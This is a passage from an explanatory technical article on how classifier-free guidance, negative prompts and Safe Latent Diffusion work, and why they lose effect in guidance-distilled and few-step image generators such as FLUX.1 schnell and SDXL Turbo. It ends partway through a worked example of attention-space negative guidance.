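# Safety guidance in guidance-distilled and few-step image generators

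## How guidance works and what distillation does to it

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers usually want to prevent it from producing some kinds of pictures, most often nudity, gore and sexual images of real people, and they can do this at several points. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, the model card for one of the German company's generators, lists filtered training data, fine-tuning that suppresses certain concepts, and filters on the prompt and the generated image.

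Another option is to steer the image while it is being generated. A negative prompt describes what the image should not contain, and at each step the software pushes the unfinished image away from that description. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) builds on this idea with a preset description of unsafe content. Such methods are training-free, meaning they change what a model generates without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. An operator can therefore add one to a model somebody else built and revise the list of exclusions without retraining.

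These safety methods rely on the generator taking dozens of small steps and making two predictions at each. Many current models make only one prediction per step, and the fastest of them also finish in one to four steps. Whether the safety methods still work on these models depends on details of the generation process.

### From noise to picture

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real images, from a little to enough to hide the picture, and adjusting the network to predict the noise they added. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's predictions to remove some of it.

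Most recent open models use a variant with simpler arithmetic, flow matching. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, set it out for the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) families. Take a clean image $x_0$ and a block of random noise $x_1$ of the same size. Every mixture of the two lies on a straight line between them:

$$z_t = (1-\sigma_t)\,x_0 + \sigma_t\,x_1$$

The noise level $\sigma_t$ runs from 1 (all noise) to 0 (clean). The direction of the line is $x_1 - x_0$, and training fits a network $v(z_t, c, t)$ to predict that direction, the velocity, from the mixture, the prompt $c$ and the time $t$. One step of generation is then

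$$z \leftarrow z + (\sigma_{\text{next}} - \sigma_{\text{now}})\,v(z, c, t)$$

Since the noise level falls, the bracket is negative and the step heads towards a clean image.

Sampling takes many steps because the prediction cannot be exact at the start. Pure noise is compatible with every image that fits the prompt, and a network trained on squared error predicts roughly the average of the directions to all of them. A single long step along that average produces a blurry image. A short step determines some of the layout, so the next prediction averages over fewer candidates, and fine detail appears in the later steps. Ziv and Sharif ran SD3.5 Large for 28 steps and FLUX.1 dev for 50, the recommended settings. Better numerical solvers allow fewer steps, but Zhou, Chen and colleagues note in *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2024) that quality degrades when the number of network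 evaluations drops to about five.

Most current models do all of this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, rather than on pixels. A separate network, the variational autoencoder, converts images into latents, which are smaller arrays of numbers, and back again. During generation, it decodes only the final latent. People therefore also use "latent" for the unfinished, still noisy $z$.

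A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and the generator's attention layers let each image patch draw on them. In the standard description, which *PP-CFG* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) follows, each image patch supplies a query and each text vector supplies a key and a value. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the weighted sum of the values goes into the patch's representation. Older models do this in dedicated cross-attention layers, where the text vectors stay fixed. SD3.5 and FLUX use joint attention, where text and image go through the same layers and the text vectors change too.

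### Classifier-free guidance

Without guidance, an image generator follows its prompt loosely. *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (Sergievskii, Turevich and Kastryulin, 2026) compares two recent models with and without classifier-free guidance (CFG). On GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position, CFG raised SD3.5 Medium's score from 0.367 to 0.655 and FLUX.2 klein 4B Base's from 0.346 to 0.786. Scores for rendering legible text rose from 0.037 to 0.443 for SD3.5 Medium and from 0.177 to 0.736 for FLUX.2 klein. Nobody ships models like these without some form of guidance, so the faster models needed a way to incorporate it.

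The method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the condition (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in later models) for a random fraction of the examples. The same network thus learns two things, what images look like given the condition and what images look like in general. At generation time they run it both ways and extrapolate. In the velocity notation, with $\varnothing$ for the empty prompt and $w$ for the guidance scale:

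$$v_{\text{CFG}} = v(z, \varnothing, t) + w\,\big[v(z, c, t) - v(z, \varnothing, t)\big]$$

At $w = 1$ the empty-prompt terms cancel and only the ordinary prompted prediction remains. Above 1 the result overshoots it. If some coordinate of the prediction is 1 without the prompt and 2 with it, a scale of 4 gives 5. (Ho and Salimans count from zero, so their weight is this scale minus one. Papers differ on the convention, and it causes a good deal of confusion.)

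A negative prompt needs no new machinery. It takes the place of the empty prompt. With $c^+$ for what the image should show and $c^-$ for what it should not:

$$v_{\text{CFG}} = v(z, c^-, t) + w\,\big[v(z, c^+, t) - v(z, c^-, t)\big]$$

Collecting terms gives $w\,v(z,c^+,t) - (w-1)\,v(z,c^-,t)$, so the negative prompt acts with strength $w - 1$. At a scale of 4, the formula subtracts three times the negative prediction, and at a scale of 1, the negative prompt has no effect.

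Ho and Salimans use Bayes' rule to suggest why overshooting helps. The ratio $p(z|c)/p(z)$ behaves like a classifier that estimates how well the noisy image $z$ fits the condition $c$, and the difference between the two predictions points in the direction that raises this ratio. Guidance then samples, approximately, from $p(z|c)$ multiplied by the ratio to the power $w-1$. With a negative prompt in the denominator, the same algebra favours images that are probable under $c^+$ and improbable under $c^-$. Ho and Salimans warn that the analogy is loose, since the outputs of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any classifier. They illustrate the related classifier-based method with three overlapping clusters of points, which move apart and shrink as guidance grows. In images, the typical result is less variety and, at high scales, oversaturated colour and broken structure.

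Guidance also doubles the computation, because each step needs the network's output under two different texts, $c^+$ and $c^-$. The text influences the image features through attention at many depths, so the features develop separately under each text, and each text requires a full evaluation of the network. SD3.5 Large at 28 steps therefore needs 56 evaluations per image.

### Distilling the guidance

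Much of the literature on fast models uses "distillation" for two different ways of reducing the number of evaluations. Guidance distillation removes the second evaluation at each step, while step distillation reduces the number of steps. Both train a student model to imitate a slower teacher, and a model may have undergone either or both.

Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, introduced guidance distillation. Their student has the teacher's architecture and starts from the teacher's weights, with one addition: the guidance scale enters the network as a number, much as the time $t$ does. In each training round they draw a noisy image and a random scale, compute what CFG would give from the teacher's two evaluations, and adjust the student to match it in one. In the notation used here the training loss is

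$$\mathbb{E}_{w,t,x}\,\big\|\,v_{\text{student}}(z_t, c, t, w) - v_{\text{CFG}}(z_t, c, t; w)\,\big\|^2$$

with a weighting over noise levels. (Their own version predicts the clean image where this one predicts the velocity.) For Stable Diffusion the stage took 3,000 gradient updates.

The guidance scale still controls the output after distillation. Meng and colleagues trained a student on small ImageNet images at scales from 1 to 5, in the convention above, then reduced it to eight steps. When the scale rose from 1.3 to 5, the student's FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), rose from 2.05 to 26.62. Its Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can identify the images easily, rose from 76 to 203. Over the same range, the teacher, which used 1,024 steps with two evaluations each, went from 2.36 to 23.94 in FID and from 75 to 225 in Inception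 score. The student therefore reproduces nearly the whole trade-off between variety and fidelity from a single input number. Training a separate student for each scale brought no clear gain.

The target in that loss always extrapolates away from the empty prompt. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook treatment of the same pipeline, makes this explicit by writing the second branch with a null condition. The student has an input for the guidance scale but none for a negative prompt. He et al. make the same observation about scale-conditioned students generally.

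FLUX.1 dev is the best-known model of this kind. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, the company trained it with guidance distillation, and the model card's sample code runs it for 50 steps at a scale of 3.5. Ziv and Sharif identify the teacher as FLUX.1 pro, whose weights are not public. FLUX.1 dev is still slow, since it makes 50 evaluations where CFG would need 100. Readers who group it with the four-step models because both are "distilled" will misread the experiments on it.

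### Distilling the steps

In the common pattern of step distillation that Zhou and colleagues describe, the teacher takes several small steps along its path from noise to image, and the student covers the same stretch in one large step. Training shrinks the gap between their end points.

Progressive distillation halves the number of sampling steps in each round. Meng and colleagues train a student to match two teacher steps with one, then make that student the new teacher and repeat. Eight rounds reduce 1,024 steps to four. The guidance scale remains adjustable throughout because their first stage made it an input to the network.

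Consistency distillation relies on the fact that all points on one path lead to the same final image. The student's predictions from different points on a path should therefore agree, and training penalises disagreement. Latent consistency models (LCM) do this in latent space. Shortcut Consistency Flow Matching (SCFM), a lighter related method that Ziv and Sharif applied to FLUX.1 dev, combines two shorter velocity steps into a target for one longer step. It is designed for generation in three to eight steps.

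Adversarial diffusion distillation trains the student with a signal from the teacher and an adversarial loss that rewards realistic output, without requiring the student to follow the teacher's path closely. This avoids the blur that one or two steps would otherwise leave. Stability AI's *SDXL-Turbo Model Card* names it as the method behind SDXL Turbo, and Ziv and Sharif report the same for SD3.5 Large Turbo. A latent version, which trains on images generated by the teacher, produced FLUX.1 schnell, as NVIDIA's *FLUX.1-schnell* page also records. The teacher used for FLUX.1 schnell and most of the recipe are undisclosed.

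Distribution matching distillation (DMD) evaluates the student's images as a population. Training adds noise to these images and obtains two estimates of which way to move them, one from the guided teacher and one from a critic network that tracks what the student currently produces. The difference between the estimates is the correction. Guidance may play an active part in this process. In its *Z-Image* documentation for Z-Image-Turbo, Tongyi-MAI, a team at Alibaba, credits DMD's success mainly to a component it calls CFG augmentation, which it describes as the "primary engine" of the process.

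With the adversarial methods, and with DMD at a fixed scale, the student trains against a guided teacher and then runs without external CFG. The student's weights absorb one guidance setting, which Ziv and Sharif call "bake-in", and users can no longer recombine two separate predictions. This is the root cause of the trouble with negative prompts in these models. Having few steps does not in itself cause bake-in. Meng and colleagues' students kept the scale as an input at four steps, and Ziv and Sharif ran their four-step SCFM student at a scale of 5, within a recommended range of 4.5 to 6. Some researchers have since trained students that also keep a negative prompt as an input.

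### What current models accept

Developers mostly state the consequences in their usage instructions. Stability AI writes that SDXL Turbo uses neither a guidance scale nor a negative prompt, and sets the scale to 0.0. In this software that setting turns guidance off, although in the formula a scale of 0 would leave only the negative prediction. ByteDance's *SDXL-Lightning* repository holds separate weights for different step counts, and ByteDance tells users to match the number of steps to the file and set CFG to 0. Z-Image-Turbo's developers replied in Tongyi-MAI's *Prompting Guide* discussion that the model "does not use negative prompts at all".

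Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* runs for 50 steps, with 28 as a reasonable compromise. The smaller FLUX.2 klein models come in a base version, trained without step or guidance distillation, and a distilled version, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B*, which runs for four steps at a guidance scale of 1.0. Z-Image has a similar pair, and Tongyi-MAI's *Z-Image* card recommends the undistilled model for full CFG and negative prompts.

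| Model | Steps | Adjustable guidance scale | Negative prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | 1–4 | No | No | Stability AI |
| SDXL-Lightning | Set by the weights file (1, 2 and 4 among them) | No | No, since CFG is off | ByteDance |
| LCM students, such as LCM-XL | 4 or fewer for LCM-XL | Yes, if training made it an input | No | Stability AI; He and colleagues |
| FLUX.1 dev | 50 | Yes, as an input (3.5) | Not in its single pass | Black Forest Labs; Ziv and Sharif |
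| FLUX.1 schnell | 1–4 | No | No | NVIDIA; Ziv and Sharif |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 4 | No | No | Ziv and Sharif |
| FLUX.2 dev | 28–50 | Yes (4) | No | Black Forest Labs |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B Base | 50 | Yes (4.0) | Not officially | Black Forest Labs |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | 4 | Left at 1.0 | No | Black Forest Labs |
| Z-Image | 28–50 | Yes (3.0–5.0) | Yes | Tongyi-MAI |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 8 | No | No | Tongyi-MAI |

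A model with an adjustable guidance scale does not necessarily accept a negative prompt. FLUX.1 dev, for example, has an adjustable scale but does not take negative prompts. Black Forest Labs states in a June 2026 help page, *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?*, that FLUX.2 as a whole does not support them either. Yet Sergievskii and colleagues ran ordinary CFG on klein 4B Base, which evaluates the model a second time with an empty prompt, and the formula allows a user to replace that empty prompt with a negative one. The company's statement probably describes what it supports more than what is mathematically possible.

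On the same help page, Black Forest Labs advises users to describe the picture they want, for instance "empty street, deserted scene" instead of "no people". This is sensible advice for composing a picture, but it is much less useful as a safety measure, because the person writing the prompt may want the content the operator is trying to exclude. A negative prompt let the operator guide the image separately from the user's text. Without it, an operator who wants to guide the image with text has to rewrite the user's prompt.

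### How studies count unsafe images

Most experiments on these controls give a model a fixed set of risky prompts and report the unsafe rate, the share of the resulting images that a detector flags. The most widely used set is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). Ziv and Sharif found many of its prompts too mild to test nudity well, so they relied mainly on 1,000 random prompts from NSFW-56k, a more explicit collection. The usual detector, NudeNet, draws boxes around body parts. Ziv and Sharif count an image as unsafe if at least one box falls in an explicit class with a confidence above 0.2. The Stable Diffusion safety checker, which came with earlier releases of that model, uses CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, to compare the whole image with unsafe concepts, and returns yes or no. An unsafe rate therefore depends on the prompt set and the detector as well as the model, so rates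 from different papers are rarely comparable.

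## Why Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts stop working

Stable Diffusion 1.4's developers trained it on more than two billion captioned web images without removing nudity or violence. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) built the I2P set from 4,703 real users' prompts and used the model to generate ten images for each. Their detectors flagged 39% of the images. Only 1.5% of the prompts had toxic wording, so a filter on bad words would have caught very little.

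An operator could put the unsafe concepts into the negative prompt. Schramowski and colleagues objected that this always changes the image substantially, even where a small correction would do, and that it takes away a field users want for their own exclusions. SLD instead makes a separate prediction for the unsafe concepts and subtracts only part of it.

### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

At each step the network makes three predictions from the same noisy latent, using the empty prompt, the user's prompt and a text $S$ that describes unsafe content. The default text is a list of 20 terms, among them "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". SLD was designed for networks that predict noise, so $\epsilon$ stands here where the velocity $v$ stood before:

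$$\epsilon_{\text{SLD}} = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,\big[\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Without $\gamma$ this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The difference $\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing$ points towards the unsafe text, and $\mu$ sets how much of it to subtract. SLD computes $\mu$ separately for every number in the latent:

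$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S|\big) & \text{where } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

(The published formula uses a maximum instead of a minimum, but the accompanying text describes a cap at 1.) The threshold $\lambda$ turns off safety guidance in the parts of the latent where the user's prompt already leads away from the unsafe text.

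Suppose the guidance scale is 5, the threshold is 0.01 and the safety scale $s_S$ is 1,000. At one position, the noise prediction is 0.10 for the empty prompt, 0.30 for the user's prompt and 0.31 for the unsafe text. The last two nearly agree, so $\mu$ reaches its cap of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.21. The result is 0.05, where ordinary guidance would have given 1.10. At another position, only the unsafe prediction differs, at 0.05. The gap of 0.25 between it and the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the threshold, so $\mu$ is 0 and the result stays at 1.10. With safety scales this large, $\mu$ is nearly always 0 or 1.

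Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* that guidance away from unwanted content should be strongest when the image is close to that content and vanish when it is far away. A plain negative prompt has a constant strength, and the difference it subtracts tends to be large when the image is unrelated to the unwanted content. They regard SLD's element-wise scale as a heuristic correction for this problem.

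SLD also has a schedule. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps it applies no safety guidance, so that the user's prompt can settle the composition. Schramowski and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 warm-up steps and never more than half the run. Momentum then strengthens the correction wherever it keeps pointing the same way:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

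The running average $\nu$ starts at zero and accumulates even during the warm-up. If unsafe content takes up much of the picture by the end of the warm-up, the guidance therefore pushes against it more strongly as soon as it begins.

The four presets differ mainly in how early and how widely they act. The last two columns give the share of images flagged on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Setting | Warm-up steps $\delta$ | Safety scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$, $\beta_m$ | All prompts | Sexual prompts |
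|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | – | – | – | – | 39% | 35% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% | 12% |
| SLD Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0, – | 29% | 23% |
| SLD Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3, 0.4 | 19% | 14% |
| SLD Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5, 0.7 | 13% | 9% |
| SLD Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.7 | 9% | 6% |

An image counted as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16, a classifier for a broad range of offensive content, flagged it. Q16 flags some harmless pictures, and Schramowski and colleagues put its false-positive rate at roughly the rate of flagged images under Max, so few of the images flagged in the Max row may be unsafe. The advantage over a negative prompt is smaller than the headline result suggests, since Medium only equals the negative prompt and Weak is clearly worse. The milder presets do change images less. On one kind of nude image, Medium added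 a bikini, while Strong and Max added something closer to a dress.

The strongest preset raised FID from 14.43 to 18.76, which means the images moved further from real photographs. In a user study, however, participants rated its images at least as good as the unguided ones in more than 60% of judgements.

SLD depends on the network having learned what unsafe content looks like, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such content from the training data. In their own test, however, SLD worked better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual images before training, than on the model trained without this filtering.

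The documentation for Hugging Face's *Diffusers*, a widely used library for running image generators, describes SLD as a pipeline for Stable Diffusion. Operators can edit the pipeline's description of unsafe content and choose among the four presets.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

Schramowski and colleagues chose a warm-up to protect the composition. Ban, Wang and colleagues later found another reason to wait, in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024). They ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and recorded its cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word connects with each part of the image. When the user asked for a woman with glasses, "glasses" connected with her head within the first four steps. When "glasses" was the negative prompt, it did so only at step eight.

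The delay follows from the guidance formula. The network processes the two prompts separately, and their effects combine only in the subtraction, so the negative prompt can't act on a face until the positive prompt has produced one. Ban and colleagues measured the strength of the negative word over ten prompt pairs and ten random seeds. It peaked around step 5 for nouns and levelled off around step 10 for adjectives such as "rusty", which need a finished object to describe.

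The negative prompt removes an object when its prediction contains the same object in the same place, so that subtracting the prediction cancels the object out. In one example, a potted plant disappeared because the negative prediction matched the plant's location between steps 4 and 7. In a failed case, the match came at step 8, when the object was nearly complete, and only its details changed.

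A negative prompt applied too early can produce the object it was meant to remove. When Ban and colleagues applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, glasses appeared on a face that had none without the negative prompt. They call this reverse activation, and their explanation is that subtracting an object's features from an empty background leaves a trace in the shape of that object, just as adding them would. The network tends to complete the trace into something realistic, and successive predictions are similar enough to keep building on it.

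Ten prompt pairs on one old model are weak evidence for exact step numbers, but the general pattern agrees with what Koulischer and colleagues derive from probability theory. Their method multiplies the guidance by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the emerging image contains the unwanted content. Heavy noise makes the content hard to recognise, so $p$ starts at a low prior value and the guidance stays weak until the content begins to appear. In both accounts, a negative prompt is effective after the start of the run and before the object is complete.

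Distilled models obstruct this process in three ways. Their software makes only one prediction per step, their weights already contain guidance, and taking a few large steps makes the predictions differ too much for subtraction to work. A model may have any or all of these problems, and some are easier for an operator to work around than others.

### Only one prediction per step

Few-step models usually run with CFG disabled (Guo and Du, 2025, *VSF*), so the network never evaluates the negative prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) needs three predictions at each step, but with CFG disabled the model makes only one.

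A programmer can fix this, because the network accepts any text and a pipeline can evaluate it two or three times per step. Generation would be slower, since SLD on a four-step model would need twelve evaluations instead of four. That is still far fewer than the 150 that SLD needs over 50 steps, so the slowdown alone would hardly rule it out. The problem lies in the content of the restored predictions.

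### Guidance applied twice

Consider a single number in the prediction. Let it be 0 with the empty prompt, 1 with the positive prompt and 0.4 with the negative prompt, and set the guidance scale to 3.5. Ordinary CFG with the negative prompt gives

$$0.4 + 3.5\,(1 - 0.4) = 2.5$$

Now take an idealised student that has absorbed the same scale of 3.5 for every text it receives. Its single prediction is already extrapolated from the empty prompt, so it gives 3.5 for the positive prompt and 1.4 for the negative one. An operator who switches external CFG back on at the usual scale gets

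$$1.4 + 3.5\,(3.5 - 1.4) = 8.75$$

The scales multiply, so the gap of 0.6 between the two texts grows by a factor of 3.5 inside the student and again by 3.5 outside it, or 12.25 altogether. This kind of overshoot appears in a picture as harsh colour and broken structure.

Turning the external scale down to 1.5 only reduces the result to 4.55, which is still above the 3.5 that the student gives with no negative prompt. On the original model, the same negative prompt lowered the value from 3.5 to 2.5. The CFG formula can subtract more of the negative prediction only by adding more of the positive one, and the student's positive prediction already includes guidance at full strength.

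In theory, SLD does better than a negative prompt at a guidance scale of 1. The negative prompt has no effect, but SLD's formula reduces to $\epsilon_p - \gamma$, which keeps the safety term. In the example, with the unsafe text in place of the negative prompt and $\mu$ at its cap, SLD on the student gives $3.5 - 1.4 = 2.1$, the same as SLD on the original model at a scale of 3.5. For an idealised student, the two results match exactly as long as $\mu$ is the same for both, because the student has already applied the guidance scale to both terms.

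Real students depart from this ideal, mainly because of the empty prompt. The distillation methods behind FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX SCFM (Ziv and Sharif's student of FLUX.1 dev) train the network's response to prompts but, according to Ziv and Sharif, never directly train its empty-prompt prediction. That prediction still changes because it comes from the same weights, but nothing keeps it in a useful relation to the prompted prediction. This affects SLD because it measures its safety term from the empty-prompt prediction.

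Ziv and Sharif measured how far the relation breaks down, using noisy versions of real photographs. For each one they computed the prediction for "nudity" minus the prediction for the empty prompt, which is the quantity SLD subtracts when its unsafe text is "nudity". The idealised student's difference vector would be longer than the teacher's but point in the same direction, giving a cosine similarity of 1. The similarity was 0.30 between SD3.5 Large Turbo and its teacher, and 0.07 between FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.1 dev, which means the latter two directions were almost unrelated. The students' vectors were also longer, by factors of about 1.2 to 3.9 for SD3.5 Large Turbo and 2 to 5 for FLUX.1 schnell, with the widest gaps at high noise.

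FLUX.1 dev may not be schnell's teacher, so part of the mismatch in these figures could come from comparing two different models. A direction that differs from the teacher's can also still lead away from nudity in the student. Even so, an operator who subtracts this difference from a few-step student has little reason to expect the effect it had on Stable Diffusion. SLD's cap does not help, because it limits $\mu$ but does not shrink the inflated difference.

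### FLUX.1 dev can still run both predictions

FLUX.1 dev still takes dozens of small steps, so negative guidance has time to change the image. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) write in *Normalized Attention Guidance* that FLUX.1 dev "lacks CFG support", which is true of its standard single pass. However, contributors to Diffusers wrote a pipeline that evaluates the network a second time with a negative prompt and combines the two predictions in the usual way. They call this "true CFG" to distinguish it from the guidance scale that the network takes as an input. Their example removes pink from a watercolour of a unicorn, with an external scale of 1.5 and the input scale left at 3.5.

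This brings a 50-step image back to 100 evaluations and gives up everything that guidance distillation saved.

The multiplication problem also arises here, and Ziv and Sharif's measurements are close to the worked example. When they raised FLUX.1 dev's guidance input from 1.0 to 3.5, the difference between the "nudity" and empty-prompt predictions grew from 17.8 to 64.1, a factor of 3.6. But the scale is an input, so an operator can lower it. With the input at 1, the idealised student returns 1 and 0.4, and external CFG at 3.5 gives 2.5 again. Ziv and Sharif suggest the same setting for a different purpose, fine-tuning a model to erase a concept, and note that it isn't available in FLUX.1 schnell or SD3.5 Large Turbo. How well FLUX.1 dev generates images with an input of 1 and external guidance would need to be tested.

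### Predictions too far apart to subtract

Suppose an operator restores the second prediction and finds a way round the doubled guidance. With one to four steps there is still a problem, which Chen and colleagues describe by rewriting CFG in terms of finished images. Every prediction implies a guess at the clean image. If $x_0^+$ is the guess under the positive prompt and $x_0^-$ the guess under the negative one, then CFG aims at

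$$x_0^{\text{CFG}} = x_0^+ + \phi\,(x_0^+ - x_0^-)$$

where $\phi$ is the guidance scale minus one. In a model with many steps, the early guesses are blurry averages with a similar layout. Their difference is a gentle shift, and new guesses after each small step keep the two from drifting far apart.

A few-step student learns to do most of the denoising in one step, so even its first prediction is a nearly complete picture. Predictions under different texts can be different pictures, with objects in different places, so subtracting one from the other no longer isolates the unwanted object. Chen and colleagues call the extrapolation "fundamentally ill-posed" in this setting and show the severe artefacts it produces.

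One-step models are the extreme case. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts*, point out that CFG was built for a process that refines its output repeatedly. With only one step, no later step can correct a bad combination, so the output is an unnatural blend of the two images. In their small one-step test, plain CFG never removed the unwanted feature.

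Guo and Du show the same failure at four steps. They prompted SD3.5 Large Turbo for a Canadian winter landscape, put "lake" in the negative prompt and forced CFG on at a scale of 2.8. The image still contained a lake, and the trees were badly oversaturated.

The findings of Ban and colleagues suggest why the lake still appears. They removed the potted plant between steps 4 and 7 of 30, roughly 10% to 23% of the way through the run. If a four-step model divides its run evenly, the first step covers 25%, so that whole window falls inside it. The negative prompt acts once on pure noise, before there is any lake to cancel, and next on an image whose layout is largely settled. This is only a rough estimate, because real schedules are not always even and a distilled model may form objects at different noise levels than Stable Diffusion 2 did.

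The students' predictions are also more sensitive to small changes in the noisy latent. Ziv and Sharif perturbed the latent slightly and measured how much the prediction changed. FLUX.1 schnell's changed about 4.8 times as much as FLUX.1 dev's, and SD3.5 Large Turbo's changed 1.8 times as much as its teacher's. The students were most sensitive at high noise, where the first step starts, so a poor combination at that step has large effects on the remaining steps.

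All three demonstrations of CFG failing come from papers that propose a replacement for it. Nguyen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Guo and Du each move the negative guidance into the attention layers, so they had an interest in showing plain CFG at its worst. Much of their evidence for the mechanism consists of example images, but they worked with several models and describe much the same artefacts. How much each cause contributes is less clear. SD3.5 Large Turbo has guidance built into its weights and also uses few steps, so the harsh colour in the winter landscape could come from applying guidance twice, while the lake may have remained because the steps are large. Ziv and Sharif's descriptions of five models show which obstacles occur together.

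| Model | One prediction per step by default | Guidance in the weights | Few large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | No | No | No |
| FLUX.1 dev | Yes | Yes, adjustable | No |
| FLUX SCFM | Yes | Yes, adjustable | Yes |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | Yes | Yes, fixed | Yes |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Yes | Yes, fixed | Yes |

FLUX SCFM is useful for separating the effects of guidance distillation from those of few-step sampling. An experimenter could set its guidance input to 1 and add external CFG, and most of the remaining failures would then be due to the small number of steps.

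### Safe Latent Diffusion in a four-step run

SLD's presets assume about 50 steps. In a four-step run, the warm-ups for Weak (15 steps), Medium (10) and Strong (7) never end, so these presets have no effect. Only Max, which has no warm-up, would act. The general advice is to use a warm-up of at least five steps that takes up no more than half the run, but a four-step run can't follow it because it requires at least ten steps.

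An operator can rescale the settings for a shorter run. The Strong setting has a warm-up of 14% of a 50-step run, which is equivalent to about half a step in a four-step run, so the realistic choices are a warm-up of zero steps or one. With a warm-up of zero, the safety term acts on pure noise. At that stage, Ban and colleagues saw negative prompts create the object they named, and the students' concept directions are most inflated. With a warm-up of one, the safety term starts after the first step has fixed much of the layout, and three corrections remain.

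Momentum also loses most of its effect. Suppose the basic correction has the same size at every step. With the momentum values from Strong and Max, momentum doubles the correction over a long run. Over four steps the multipliers are only 1, 1.15, 1.28 and 1.39, so even the last step gets just 39% of the increase that a long run would reach.

These calculations have not been tested directly. Schramowski and colleagues evaluated SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Nguyen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Guo and Du used plain CFG in their experiments on few-step models, and Ziv and Sharif tested concept erasure. The claim that SLD fails on SDXL Turbo or FLUX.1 schnell is therefore an inference from SLD's formula and from the behaviour of plain CFG. The inference is strong for the published presets, three of which cannot switch on. It is weaker for a version adapted to these models,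 with a guidance scale of 1 and a warm-up of one step. That version avoids the doubled guidance, so it would fail only if the student's empty-prompt prediction is as poor a reference point as Ziv and Sharif's measurements suggest, or if three corrections come too late.

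## The case for restoring negative prompts inside the attention layers

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) subtracts one finished prediction from another, but in a few-step model the two predictions can be different pictures. Nguyen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Guo and Du conclude that the subtraction happens too late. A distilled network still responds to any text it receives, and the text changes the image through the attention layers. The three groups argue that removing the unwanted content in those layers makes negative prompts work on an existing model without retraining it.

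On their conference slides, Nguyen and colleagues write, "We intervene at the semantic level, BEFORE pixels are ever generated." The slides also show a long negative prompt of the kind popular on image-sharing sites. Most of its terms describe poor drawing, but "nsfw" and "nudity" are among the last. An operator could attach a list like this to every request.

Writing "no nudity" into the ordinary prompt is a poor substitute for a negative prompt, because text encoders handle negation badly. When Guo and Du compared sentences using CLIP, "a dog running" and "a dog not running" had a similarity of 0.92, higher than the 0.87 between "a dog" and "a dog running". A prompt for a scientist without glasses can even produce glasses more often than one that doesn't mention them. With a separate negative prompt, the operator only has to name the unwanted content, because the method negates it arithmetically.

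### Two texts acting on one image

Attention-space guidance computes each image patch's attention output for both prompts:

$$Z^+ = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q (K^+)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V^+, \qquad Z^- = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q (K^-)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V^-$$

Here $Q$ holds the queries, $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of each prompt, and $d$ is the length of a key. $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ are the attention outputs for the same patch under the positive and negative prompts. The same weights turn both prompts into keys and values, so the model needs no new parameters.

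In CFG, the image features develop separately under each text, but this scheme applies both texts to the same features, and the layer passes on a single combined result. The correction also happens in many layers, so even a one-step model receives a series of adjustments where CFG would make one.

*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the shared features matter. The researchers ran an attention-space method on FLUX.1 dev, then changed it so that the negative branch computed its own image features. Distortions in the shape of a handbag and a lamppost appeared in their two example images. Two images are weak evidence, but the distortions resemble the object-shaped traces that Ban and colleagues saw when a negative prompt acted too early.

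### NASA subtracts the negative output

Nguyen and colleagues' method, Negative-Away Steer Attention (NASA), is the simplest. It replaces the layer's normal output with

$$Z^{\text{NASA}} = Z^+ - a\,Z^-$$

where $a$ sets the strength.

Suppose each prompt has a single token and the attention output for one patch has only two numbers. A lone token gets all the attention, so the output is simply that token's value. Let $Z^+ = (1, 0)$ and $Z^- = (0.6, 0.8)$. The first number might stand for a person, which both prompts involve, and the second for nudity, which only the negative prompt brings in. With $a = 0.5$,

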